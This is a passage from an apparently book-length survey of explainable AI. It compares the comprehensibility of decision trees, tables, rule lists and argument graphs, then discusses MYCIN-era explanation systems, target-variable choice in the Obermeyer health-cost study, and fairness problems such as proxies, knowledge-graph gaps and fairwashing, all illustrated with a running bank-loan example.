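Even a perfectly accurate explanation of a decision doesn't help Ana if she misreads it. Stan and colleagues argue that rules, trees and structured knowledge are closer to human reasoning than explanations that highlight pixels or score features. But few of the 273 studies they reviewed tested explanations on people, and evaluation methods varied widely. They recommend user studies, or tests designed for auditors, when the stakes are high.

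The user studies that do exist measure different things. Suppose the bank gives its tree to Marta, a loan officer. A researcher could test whether she can:

- predict what the tree will decide about another applicant
- notice when the tree has made a mistake
- make better lending decisions with the tree's help than without it

The researcher could also ask Marta whether she feels she understands the tree. Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on the others. If the tree contains a bad rule, Marta might predict every refusal without noticing that some are mistakes. She might also feel sure she understands the tree while misreading it.

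### Trees, tables and rules

Many older studies compared ways of presenting similar models. For example, the bank could rewrite its tree as a decision table, with one row for each path:

| Income at least €30,000 | Debts over half of income | Two years in the job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | refuse |
| yes | no | either | grant |
| no | either | yes | grant |
| no | either | no | refuse |

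It could also use a rule list, which people read from the top until a rule applies:

1. If income is under €30,000 and the applicant has held the job for less than two years, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is at least €30,000 and debts exceed half of income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, grant.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared tables, trees and two kinds of rules. Business students used them to classify cases, check statements about a model and judge whether two models were equivalent. The students were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and also found them easiest to use. However, none of them had used any of the formats before, as Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) point out in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*

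Other experiments had different results. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes one in which trees worked better than tables for simulating investment strategies, and another in which structured text worked better than both for identifying specific conditions. *RuleMatrix* (2018) notes that there is no consensus that trees are the best way to display rules. The best format probably depends on the task. A table puts all the conditions for a case in one row, while a tree shows which question to ask next.

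There is better evidence that people struggle with ordered rule lists. Bastani and colleagues tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning on a decision tree and a rule list, both extracted from the same model of diabetes risk. The students answered questions about the tree more accurately, even though it had 31 nodes and was much larger than the list. For one question about the list, they had to see that only its first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. Only 65% got this right, compared with 91% for the matching question about the tree.

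A rule list can be hard to follow because each line depends on all the lines above it. A reader who has forgotten the bank's first two rules can't tell when the third, "otherwise, grant", applies. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, in which rules joined by "else-if" produced the lowest accuracy of five methods. Bastani and colleagues found no significant difference between a tree and an unordered set of rules for a program that balances a pole on a cart.

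They also checked whether someone who read each explanation correctly would get the right answer about the original model. The tree's answers matched the original model's on all four questions about diabetes risk, and the rule list's answers matched on three.

### What slows readers down

Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Difficulty depended most on how far down the tree people had to go to find the answer. That should help Ana, who has to follow only two tests to understand her refusal. But the study doesn't show that people could follow a tree with hundreds of leaves.

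Two larger studies examined the wording of rules. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked people to check whether a recommendation followed from a set of rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) also asked people to predict recommendations and to judge whether changing one fact would change whether a recommendation was correct. Both studies used invented rules about the food and medicine of aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew.

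The table gives the estimated number of extra seconds people needed to answer. The ranges cover the two settings, food and medicine.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Defining new concepts separately instead of spelling them out in the rules | 11.8 to 15.3 | 7.9 to 13.0 |

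In the second study, the effect of extra lines was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Most of the changes had little effect on accuracy in either study, possibly because the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who did badly on practice questions. These exclusions left 452 of 600 people in the first study and 367 of 900 in the second.

The type of question affected accuracy more. In most of Lage and colleagues' experiments, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed fact than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Ana faces the harder kind of question when she asks what would get her the loan. The bank should therefore tell her which changes would be enough, rather than expect her to work them out from the tree.

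The last row of the table shows that people were faster when the rules repeated a whole phrase than when they defined a new word for it. This surprised the researchers, who had expected definitions to save time. In one example, the rules defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then used "windy" in place of the phrase.

This is a problem for ontologies, which consist largely of definitions. Ana's refusal depends on the terms "at-risk employer" and "insecure income". She might understand it sooner if the bank said it doesn't lend to people whose employer belongs to an insolvent company. But the terms in the experiments were new to everyone and useful for only one question. Marta, who might deal with "insecure income" every day, could well find the shorthand quicker. Familiar terms may even help, since the volunteers who tested Trepan Reloaded did better with trees that favoured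 general concepts.

### One path or the whole tree

Ana's path explains her refusal but not how the bank treats other applicants. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations based on one path with explanations based on a whole tree, using trees that predicted the risk of heart disease. Some explanations gave only the rule that classified a patient as high risk. Others listed every rule that leads to a high-risk prediction and then identified the one that applied to the patient. All were written in sentences, without a drawing of the tree.

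The 49 people in the analysis read both kinds, marked the features they thought the model used, and rated their own understanding:

| Explanation | Features judged wrongly | Rated understanding (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One path, smaller tree | 7% | 0.71 |
| Whole tree, smaller tree | 19% | 0.72 |
| One path, larger tree | 13% | 0.67 |
| Whole tree, larger tree | 30% | 0.74 |

The explanation with the most errors also had the highest rating, although the differences between ratings were not statistically significant. People didn't seem to notice that they understood the longer explanations less well.

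The comparison of errors is not quite fair, because the researchers required people to identify only the features on the path when they saw one path, but every feature when they saw the whole tree. The wording also caused some mistakes. Many people confused similar measures of cholesterol. When an explanation said that a patient was at high risk "even if" something else was true, about half or more of readers left out the feature mentioned after "even if".

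Eleven participants strongly preferred the single path, while the other 38 rated the whole tree higher. More than 80% of the participants were 30 or younger, so few had reason to worry about heart disease. Patients who had to act on the prediction might read more carefully or want different information.

### A tree or a description in words

In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) tested how well 231 people could predict the behaviour of a simulated car. They watched short clips of the car on a highway and chose what it would do next. They then repeated the task with one of four explanations: a decision tree of the car's rules, a written description of the tree, a simplified description with indented lines, or a computer program.

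People who had the tree correctly predicted more of the car's actions than people who had either description, but people rated the simplified description more useful than the tree. The paper reports these effects as estimates from a statistical model, not as average scores, so it's hard to judge how much the tree helped. People recruited online wrote the original descriptions, so some of the tree's advantage may come from vague wording in the descriptions.

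The overall result doesn't show that people with little experience of computing made better predictions with the simplified description than with the tree or the program. Most loan applicants are probably more like this group than like the machine-learning students who did well with Bastani's trees. A format that doesn't suit the reader can also do harm. One participant reported that the program only made them doubt their first answer.

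In a small study in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people worked faster with a decision tree or a rule list than with a neural network, and rated the tree and the list easier to use and interpret. This is a low standard, since few people would want to work through a network's arithmetic.

### The same reasoning as text and as a graph

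These studies mainly tested whether people could follow an explanation. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation helped people decide when to accept an AI system's reasoning. They showed 204 people in the United States a language model's reasoning, either as text or as an argument graph.

The graph had a box for each premise and conclusion, with lines showing which statements supported or opposed others. Where possible, the boxes contained short triples like those in a knowledge graph, such as (5am–6am, walking toward, Statue of Liberty). People could hover over a box to see the full sentence, and could open or close parts of the graph. The text version gave the same full sentences under headings and in bullet points, so the experiment tested only the presentation.

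About half the participants solved verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from clues. The rest solved visual puzzles, which involved finding the missing picture in a grid of shapes. For each of 15 questions, participants gave a first answer, read the model's reasoning and then gave a final answer. The reasoning supported a wrong answer in five of the questions, and nobody told the participants which ones.

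The table shows how results with the graph differed from results with the text. The first four rows are in percentage points, and the last is in points on a rating scale.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong reasoning (over-trust) | −14 | no clear change |
| Replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one | +13 | −23 |
| Rejected correct reasoning (under-trust) | no clear change | +19 |
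| Accepted correct reasoning or rejected wrong reasoning (appropriate trust) | no clear change | −17 |
| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |

In the verbal puzzles, graphs made people less likely to accept the model's mistakes, but only on hard questions, where over-trust fell by 20 points and error correction rose by 18. People found the graphs less usable and more demanding than text. In the visual puzzles, graphs made decisions worse on easy and hard questions, yet people found them more engaging and helpful.

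The benefit of graphs in verbal puzzles also seemed to depend on the reader. Only the half of participants who most enjoy difficult thinking clearly followed fewer mistakes with graphs. But across both kinds of puzzle, people who enjoy difficult thinking more also showed a larger increase in rejecting correct reasoning when they used graphs.

### Why the result reversed

Wang and colleagues think the graph suited verbal puzzles but not visual ones. A verbal puzzle consists of statements, and each box in the graph contains one step of the argument, so a reader can check the steps one at a time and find the one that doesn't follow. In a visual puzzle, the evidence is in the picture, but the graph describes the shapes in words, so the reader has to remember the picture while trying to match each box to it. Some participants, including about a quarter of those who read the text version, asked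 for highlights on the picture itself.

The researchers also suggest that graphs gave people a false sense of understanding in the visual puzzles. People spent an average of 28 seconds per question with the graph and 37 with the text, but felt the graph helped them more.

The figures support the first explanation better than the second. Under-trust rose by 19 points. Because the reasoning was correct in 10 of the 15 questions, that rise accounts for about 12 of the 17 points lost in appropriate trust. A false sense of understanding alone should have led people to accept more of the reasoning, both correct and wrong. More likely, many people glanced at the graph, couldn't connect it to the picture and relied on their own judgement.

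The ratings for verbal puzzles may be low partly because the graphs helped people catch the AI's mistakes, which would give them reason to be less satisfied with the model. About 23% of the people who used graphs for these puzzles linked their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was right, compared with 6% for visual puzzles.

### How far the graph results apply

The improvement in verbal puzzles may not mean much for everyday use. Overall, appropriate trust did not clearly improve, and the drop in over-trust was barely statistically significant, though the result for hard questions was much stronger. A third of the reasoning in the experiment was wrong. If the bank's model were wrong in only one case in 20, a 14-point drop in over-trust would prevent fewer than one bad decision per 100 cases. Even a small increase in the rejection of correct reasoning could cancel this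 out.

The study also doesn't test faithfulness, because the researchers chose each answer first and then had GPT-5.4 write reasoning to support it. In a separate check of 60 graphs supporting wrong answers, half contained a wrong conclusion based on good evidence, and 43% contained false or otherwise faulty evidence. A careful reader could find such faults, but not a reason that the model left out of its argument.

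Puzzles also have one right answer, whereas lending requires people to weigh risks and values that don't divide easily into steps. Wang and colleagues note this limit and add that their results apply to one graph design. A visual explanation drawn on the picture might have worked much better.

### What should the bank show, and to whom?

The bank can't rely on people's preferences to choose a format. People preferred the less effective format in both halves of the Graphionale experiment, and in the car study, the format that seemed most useful didn't lead to the best predictions. The students in Huysmans and colleagues' study did prefer the tables, which were also the format they used best. The bank would therefore have to test what people do with each format to know whether their preferences are a good guide.

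For Ana, a short description of her own path through the tree is probably best. It should state the conditions in ordinary words and list the changes that would lead to a loan. She may also want to see the whole tree, but the bank shouldn't assume she understands it just because she says she does.

Marta handles many applications, so she has more reason to learn a format. A table would suit her if she mainly looks up individual cases. An auditor with technical training who wants to know which features matter for which applicants would probably do better with a tree than with an ordered rule list. Nobody in these studies used a very large tree, and more detail can make readers less careful. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which very detailed explanations from medical software increased doctors' trust but made them rely too much on the software.

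If a language model writes long arguments about applications, an argument graph might help Marta with difficult cases, provided she is willing to work through it. When the evidence is a picture, such as a photo of a damaged house, the bank should mark the photo instead of graphing the argument.

There is much less evidence about paths through knowledge graphs and derivations from ontologies. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of recommendations in which people found graph-based explanations more usable than scores for each feature, but sometimes understood text explanations better. The experiments with alien recipes suggest that unfamiliar definitions slow readers down, but those experiments used simple rules, not the logic of an ontology. Before the bank sends Ana a chain of triples or a set of axioms, it should ask some applicants to read one and say what they would do next.

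## Why does a trace of the reasoning leave out its purpose?

Ana's path through the bank's tree doesn't show why two years in a job matter or what the bank hopes to achieve by testing for them. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s with MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics.

### What MYCIN could explain

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. To find the cause of a patient's meningitis, it looked for rules with conclusions about the cause, then used other rules or the doctor's answers to check whether their conditions were met.

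A doctor could answer any of MYCIN's questions by typing "WHY". In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. When the doctor first typed WHY, MYCIN replied that this would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. The next WHY showed that immunosuppression helped establish whether the patient had received steroids. The last led to a rule that, in bacterial meningitis, steroids are evidence for certain organisms, such as *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.4.

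These answers were faithful because they came from the rules MYCIN was using. But *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) points out that the program treated every WHY as a question about which rule needed the fact and what that rule would conclude. It had no information to answer any other kind of "why". Clancey discovered how limiting this was when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students.

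### The rule about tetracycline

One of MYCIN's rules ruled out tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under 8. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he knew what all the words in the rule meant but couldn't understand why it was correct. The full reasoning goes like this:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug builds up in the child's growing bones.
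3. The child's teeth become permanently discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. Therefore, don't prescribe the drug.

The rule contains only the first and last steps. Steps 2 and 3 are medical facts, and step 4 is a judgement about what is bad for a child. MYCIN gave the right advice without these three steps, so a trace of its reasoning couldn't include them.

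Step 4 is easy to overlook because almost everyone agrees with it. Clancey remarks that people don't feel a need to ask why anyone would mind having black teeth. The judgement matters when it conflicts with another aim. If the infection could kill the child, a doctor who knows the reason for the rule may decide to break it and accept the stained teeth. A doctor who has seen only the rule doesn't know whether the harm it prevents is stained teeth or something fatal, and so can't weigh that harm against the danger of the infection.

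The missing steps are the same for every patient, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them each time. Clancey found that doctors often couldn't explain rules they believed and followed. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a rule for prescribing two antibiotics together that leaves out the fact that they work better in combination.

According to Clancey, the certainty attached to a rule about causes generally combined the probability of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing a treatment. The 0.4 for *E. coli* might therefore be higher than the evidence alone would warrant, because missing the infection would be dangerous, but a doctor couldn't tell this from the trace.

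### Adding the reasons behind the rules

Clancey's next system, NEOMYCIN, separated the general strategy of diagnosis from the medical facts. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a strategy of 30 tasks and 74 "metarules", none of which mentions medicine. When a user asked why NEOMYCIN had asked about a recent stay in hospital, it replied that it was completing the picture by looking generally into the patient's medical history.

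NEOMYCIN could explain why it asked a question at a particular point by citing the metarules that made up its strategy. MYCIN often had no good reason for the timing of a question, because it tried rules in the order in which people had entered them. But NEOMYCIN still couldn't explain why its strategy was a good one. Hasling and colleagues left the reasons for the metarules to future work.

William Swartout's system XPLAIN could explain why a rule existed. Swartout worked on a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too large. When a doctor asked why an early version asked for the patient's calcium level, it replied that it was checking sensitivities as a step in beginning therapy. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) compares such a program to a recipe that leaves out what the baking powder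 does, which a cook can still follow to bake a good cake.

Swartout's solution was to have another program write the advisor and keep a record of how it did so. This program worked from two sources:

- A domain model contained medical facts. For example, low potassium and digitalis both increase the chance that the wrong part of the heart will set its rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance called ventricular fibrillation.
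- Domain principles contained general methods. One was to reduce the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that causes the same dangerous effect as the drug.

The program started with the goal "administer digitalis" and divided it into smaller goals. It matched the principle to the facts about potassium and produced the instruction to reduce the dose when potassium is low. If a doctor then asked why the advisor needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could use the record to give the medical reason.

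Writing down the reasons also exposed an error. The earlier advisor had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reports that the disease didn't fit the new principle because, according to the medical literature, it instead slows the removal of digitalis from the body.

XPLAIN still couldn't explain why anyone should give digitalis, because it started from that goal. It also couldn't weigh its advice against other aims. Swartout imagines the advisor recommending at 11 p.m. that a patient take a dose three hours later. Most doctors would give the dose earlier and let the patient sleep, because the exact timing hardly matters with digitalis, but XPLAIN had no way to tell them that the timing was flexible.

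### Three questions about one decision

"Why?" can therefore be a request for three different things:

| Question | A six-year-old with an infection | Ana's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps led to the result? | The patient is under 8, so no tetracycline. | Her income is under €30,000 and she has been in her job for less than two years, so the bank refuses. |
| Why are those steps sound? | Tetracycline discolours growing teeth. | None of the four past borrowers with a low income and a new job repaid. |
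| What is the decision for? | To cure the infection with as little harm as possible. | Perhaps to limit the bank's losses, or to keep people out of debts they can't afford. |

Ana's path shows only the steps. The evidence that justifies them is in the bank's past records, not in the tree, and Ana might reasonably object that four borrowers are very few. An ontology can include some of the reasons if someone writes them as axioms, but every derivation starts from axioms it doesn't explain.

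Ana's path is the same whatever the purpose, but the purpose can affect what should happen next. Suppose Ana's mother offers to guarantee the loan. If the bank only wants to limit its losses, Marta, the loan officer, has a good reason to make an exception. If it wants to protect applicants from debts they can't afford, the guarantee doesn't help, because Ana would still struggle to pay and her mother could end up in debt too.

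*From Data to Wisdom* (Eduardo, 2026) makes a similar distinction for modern AI between predicting something, judging how reliable the prediction is, and deciding what to do about it. Even a well-supported prediction doesn't determine the right action, which also depends on goals, acceptable risks and the alternatives.

### The purpose of a learned model

People set a learned model's purpose mainly by choosing its target variable, the outcome it learns to predict, because they don't write its rules one by one. For the bank's tree, the target is the column that records whether each borrower repaid. The algorithm picks each test by how well it separates borrowers who repaid from those who didn't. If the bank replaced that column with one recording whether each borrower was profitable, the same algorithm could grow a different tree, because a borrower who repays late may pay a lot in fees.

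The target is often a stand-in for something harder to measure. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that wants to find good employees and trains a model to predict who will rarely be late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, the model would put them at a disadvantage, even if they do the job better than their colleagues.

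### Predicting cost in place of need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found a mismatch of this kind in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to admit others who scored above the 55th percentile.

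The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The algorithm looked unbiased by this standard, but Black patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score.

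The health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, such as transport and time off work, and to problems between Black patients and the health system, including mistrust and doctors' biases. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

To measure the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what the models predicted:

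| Target | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients. None of the models used race as an input. (A better-known figure from the study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. It is not the result of a retrained model.)

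The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### What would a perfect tree have shown?

Suppose the hospital had a decision tree that matched the original algorithm for every patient, and every doctor understood it. One path might test for at least two emergency visits and more than $20,000 of care in the past year, and end in "high risk". No test would use race. Reporting the accuracy of each leaf would also be reassuring, because the hospital would check the predictions against costs.

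If the tree's leaves had given amounts in dollars, a doctor might have asked why the hospital was using spending to measure need. A leaf labelled "high risk" would make that question less likely. But even a doctor who knew that the target was cost couldn't have learned from the tree that Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found this by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results.

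A perfect tree of the model that predicts chronic conditions would be just as faithful as a perfect tree of the cost model, so the hospital can't use faithfulness to choose between the models. The choice depends on what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since the programme aimed partly to save money. However, they note that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and don't reduce costs overall, which is a reason to predict avoidable costs or illness instead.

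### Can the structure record its own purpose?

Provenance vocabularies record where things came from. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, links entities such as datasets to the activities that produced them and the people or programs responsible. Software can record much of this automatically. For the hospital, a PROV record could have shown that the target was total medical spending and who chose it. But PROV has no core term for a purpose, so someone would have to add the reason for the choice.

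The *Explanation Ontology* (2020) describes explanations themselves, linking each one to the recommendation it explains, the AI task that produced the recommendation and the user who receives the explanation. This could help a hospital track which explanation went to a doctor and which to a patient, but the developers would have to supply a description of the system and its users. Even a complete set of these links wouldn't show that cost is a good measure of need.

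Goal models come closer to recording purpose. Software engineers use them to plan systems by drawing broad goals at the top and the means of achieving them below. A goal model for the hospital might look like this:

```
Improve the health of patients with complex needs
└── Find the patients who would benefit most
    └── Rank patients by future need
        └── Predict next year's costs
```

Reading the diagram upwards explains why each step is there. The diagram also shows the move from need to cost on a single line, where a doctor could challenge it. XPLAIN's record had a similar shape, but it started at "administer digitalis", with no broader goal above it. The people who run the programme have to supply the broader goals, because no algorithm can find them in the patient data.

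Eduardo starts from the familiar hierarchy of data, information, knowledge and wisdom. He restores understanding, a layer that later versions usually omit, which covers judging how reliable a model is. Purpose belongs to wisdom, which he defines as informed judgement about goals, values, trade-offs and consequences, and he insists that wisdom means more than optimising a number. His worked examples from finance, health insurance and medical claims show how to organise the questions, but the institution would still have to answer them. The examples don't show whether people who use the framework choose better targets.

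A hospital could at least use SHACL, a language for validating data, to reject any model without a recorded target, a stated aim and evidence that the two match. This check would catch a missing entry but not a false one. A developer could have sincerely written "patients who cost more need more care", which is true on average, and the model would have passed.

Better data can sometimes close the gap between target and aim. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes aims that an institution could measure with more effort, such as detailed health needs, from those that nobody can observe directly, such as who has committed crimes. In the second case, whoever writes the record should state that the target is a stand-in and describe how it could mislead.

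### Does purpose belong in the documentation?

One could reply that the purpose doesn't belong in a trace. The bank has the same aims for every applicant, so the model's documentation should state them, and an explanation for Ana should focus on the facts that decided her case. Experienced doctors skip the justifications for their rules for much the same reason.

This is a good argument against repeating the full reasoning in every letter. It also assigns responsibility correctly, because the choice of target affects everyone and an individual applicant can do little about it. A patient with a perfect explanation of her own score could not have discovered what Obermeyer and colleagues found by comparing thousands of patients.

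But documentation can be wrong or out of date. The stated aim of the hospital's algorithm was to predict health needs, but it predicted costs. Clancey originally saw the reasons behind a rule as objective documentation of why it was correct. By 1993, he thought this documentation should record how earlier versions of the rule had failed in use, since the reasons for and against a rule change with circumstances. For the hospital, that would mean recording that using cost as the target had led the algorithm to underestimate illness among Black patients.

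The people who apply a model also need to know its purpose when a case is unusual, as the doctor does when an infection threatens a child's life. Suppose Ana has done the same work at the same factory for ten years, but the bank's records show a new job because Delmar took over the factory eight months ago. If her letter explained that the bank uses time in the job to judge whether income is stable, she would know to mention the ten years, and Marta would have a reason to count them.

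## What do these explanations leave out about ethics, and what does the law require?

A model can have a clear purpose, serve it as well as any alternative, and still treat people unfairly. Making the model readable doesn't make it fair, although it can make the unfairness easier to argue about.

### Three rules about reoffending

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) describes CORELS, a program that searches for the best short rule list for a set of data. It produced the three-rule model that Rudin holds up as an alternative to COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending. One of its lists works like this:

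1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict that he will reoffend within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

Lists from CORELS were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. Results varied by nearly two percentage points from one test to the next, so the two are about equally accurate.

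Anyone can follow this list, but it doesn't show whether its grounds are fair. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with a clean record will reoffend, and that a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences won't. Courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency, but here it counts against the man.

Records of prior offences contain only the offences that the police found out about. This weakens the case for treating prior offences as a fairer ground because people are responsible for what they did. Suppose two 30-year-old men have each committed eight offences. The police detect half of all offences in the first man's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's, so the first has four on his record, the second has two, and Rule 3 applies only to the first.

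The list has no test for race, but both CORELS and COMPAS had much higher false positive rates for Black people than for white people. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, they wrongly predicted reoffending more often for those who were Black. A reader would be unlikely to discover this from the three rules alone.

### Fair by which measure?

It might seem that the designers should simply remove such gaps. However, there are several gaps one could remove, and removing one can leave another in place. Here is an invented example with two groups of 100 people:

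| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 25 |
| People predicted to reoffend | 50 | 25 |
| Correct predictions of reoffending | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| People who don't reoffend but were predicted to | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 75 (13%) |

A prediction of reoffending is equally reliable in both groups. Yet among people who don't reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely to get a wrong prediction. This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $t$ the share of reoffenders that the model catches, and $v$ the share of its predictions of reoffending that are correct. The false positive rate is then

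$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times t$$

If $v$ and $t$ are the same for both groups but $p$ differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the model correctly identifies no reoffenders or never wrongly predicts reoffending.

*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) presents FairCORELS, a version of CORELS that lets users choose a measure of fairness and limit the gap between groups on that measure. One rule list, whose predictions are about equally reliable across groups, was 64.5% accurate. Another, which limits the difference in error rates, was 59.1% accurate. These are single examples, so they don't show how much one kind of fairness generally reduces accuracy. The first rule in the 64.5% list still applies to men aged 18 to 20, so narrowing one gap didn't stop the list from treating young men and young women differently.

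Somebody has to decide which measure matters most, and the finished list contains no trace of that decision.

### A tree that never asks about ethnicity

Suppose the bank gets 1,000 applications, 200 of them from an ethnic minority. Most of the minority live in a district called Eastgate:

| | Eastgate | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 160 | 40 |
| Majority applicants | 80 | 720 |
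| Share of each group who would repay | 70% | 90% |

The bank wants at least an 80% chance of repayment, so its decision tree tests only whether an applicant lives in Eastgate. The bank refuses those who do and grants everyone else a loan.

The tree refuses 80% of minority applicants and 10% of majority applicants. The gap is about as wide among people who would have repaid. Of the 148 such people in the minority (112 in Eastgate and 36 elsewhere), the tree refuses 112, or 76%. Of the 704 in the majority, it refuses 56, or 8%.

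The bank could give each refused applicant a perfectly faithful explanation, "You live in Eastgate," and truthfully add that its software has no data on anyone's ethnicity. This is no defence, because leaving ethnicity out protects nobody. The two groups repay equally often within each district, so including ethnicity wouldn't improve the tree's predictions. The district already acts as a proxy, or stand-in, for ethnicity.

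Deleting the district may not help either. If most people in Eastgate use the same bank branch, a new tree could test the branch and refuse nearly the same people. Of the 240 people refused, 168 would have repaid, and the lender can't tell them from the rest by district. It would do better to look for facts about individuals, such as how steady their income has been.

To find the problem, the bank has to know which applicants belong to the minority, but EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception applies only if other data, including artificial data, wouldn't work, and the company must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A bank that uses someone else's credit-scoring system may run such a check, but the new provision doesn't require it to.

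### Who fits the ontology, and who is in the graph?

People make similar choices when they build an ontology or a knowledge graph, usually before anyone applies for a loan. The loan ontology of Confalonieri and colleagues divides gender into male and female. Suppose the bank adds axioms stating that every person is one or the other and nobody is both. If a clerk records an applicant as neither, the ontology becomes inconsistent. If the clerk leaves the applicant's gender blank, the reasoner infers that the applicant is male or female.

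The contradiction at least draws attention to the axiom, but a narrow definition can exclude people without causing any error. If the bank defines secure income as a permanent contract with one employer, a nurse who has worked shifts at the same three hospitals for twenty years has no secure income under that definition. The reasoner will refuse her, and the minimal axiom set that explains the refusal will be valid.

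A knowledge graph can also lead to unfair decisions if it covers some people better than others. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose employer belongs to an insolvent group, as 10% of factories and 10% of care homes do. If the graph records the owners of 90% of the factories but only 30% of the care homes, the bank will refuse 9% of factory workers and 3% of care workers, although the risk is the same. Refused applicants cannot detect this unfairness from their explanations, because each explanation shows a true chain of facts and leaves out the chains missing from the graph.

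Large public graphs have gaps of this kind. DBpedia and YAGO take many of their facts from Wikipedia, and volunteers in the Women in Red project track what share of Wikipedia biographies are about women. In the English edition, it was about 15% in 2014 and about 20% in 2025. Some of the gap exists because women were long shut out of many of the positions that make people famous, and some because of what editors chose to write about. A link predictor trained on such a graph gets about four examples of a man's life for every example of a woman's, and it can't separate the two causes.

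### A fair-looking copy

A surrogate can also hide a difference in how a model treats two groups. Suppose the bank's neural network refuses 300 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men, and the bank publishes a tree that copies it with 95% fidelity but refuses 250 women and 250 men. The tree disagrees with the network about only 50 people in each group, so its fidelity is the same for women and men. Yet it shows no gap between their refusal rates.

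Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, who named this practice "fairwashing" in 2019, found that a readable copy can match an unfair model on most cases while looking considerably fairer. A method that produces a fair-looking tree by accident has the same effect. A copy can also look less fair than the original. The ontology-guided loan tree tested gender first, but that was poor evidence that the network did.

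An auditor therefore shouldn't judge a model's fairness from a surrogate, however high its fidelity. In this example, counting the network's refusals would reveal the gap. That requires access to the network's decisions, each applicant's group, and cases chosen by the auditor rather than the bank. A surrogate can still help an auditor decide where to look, as one did with the diabetes model of Bastani and colleagues.

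### Writing ethics into the structure

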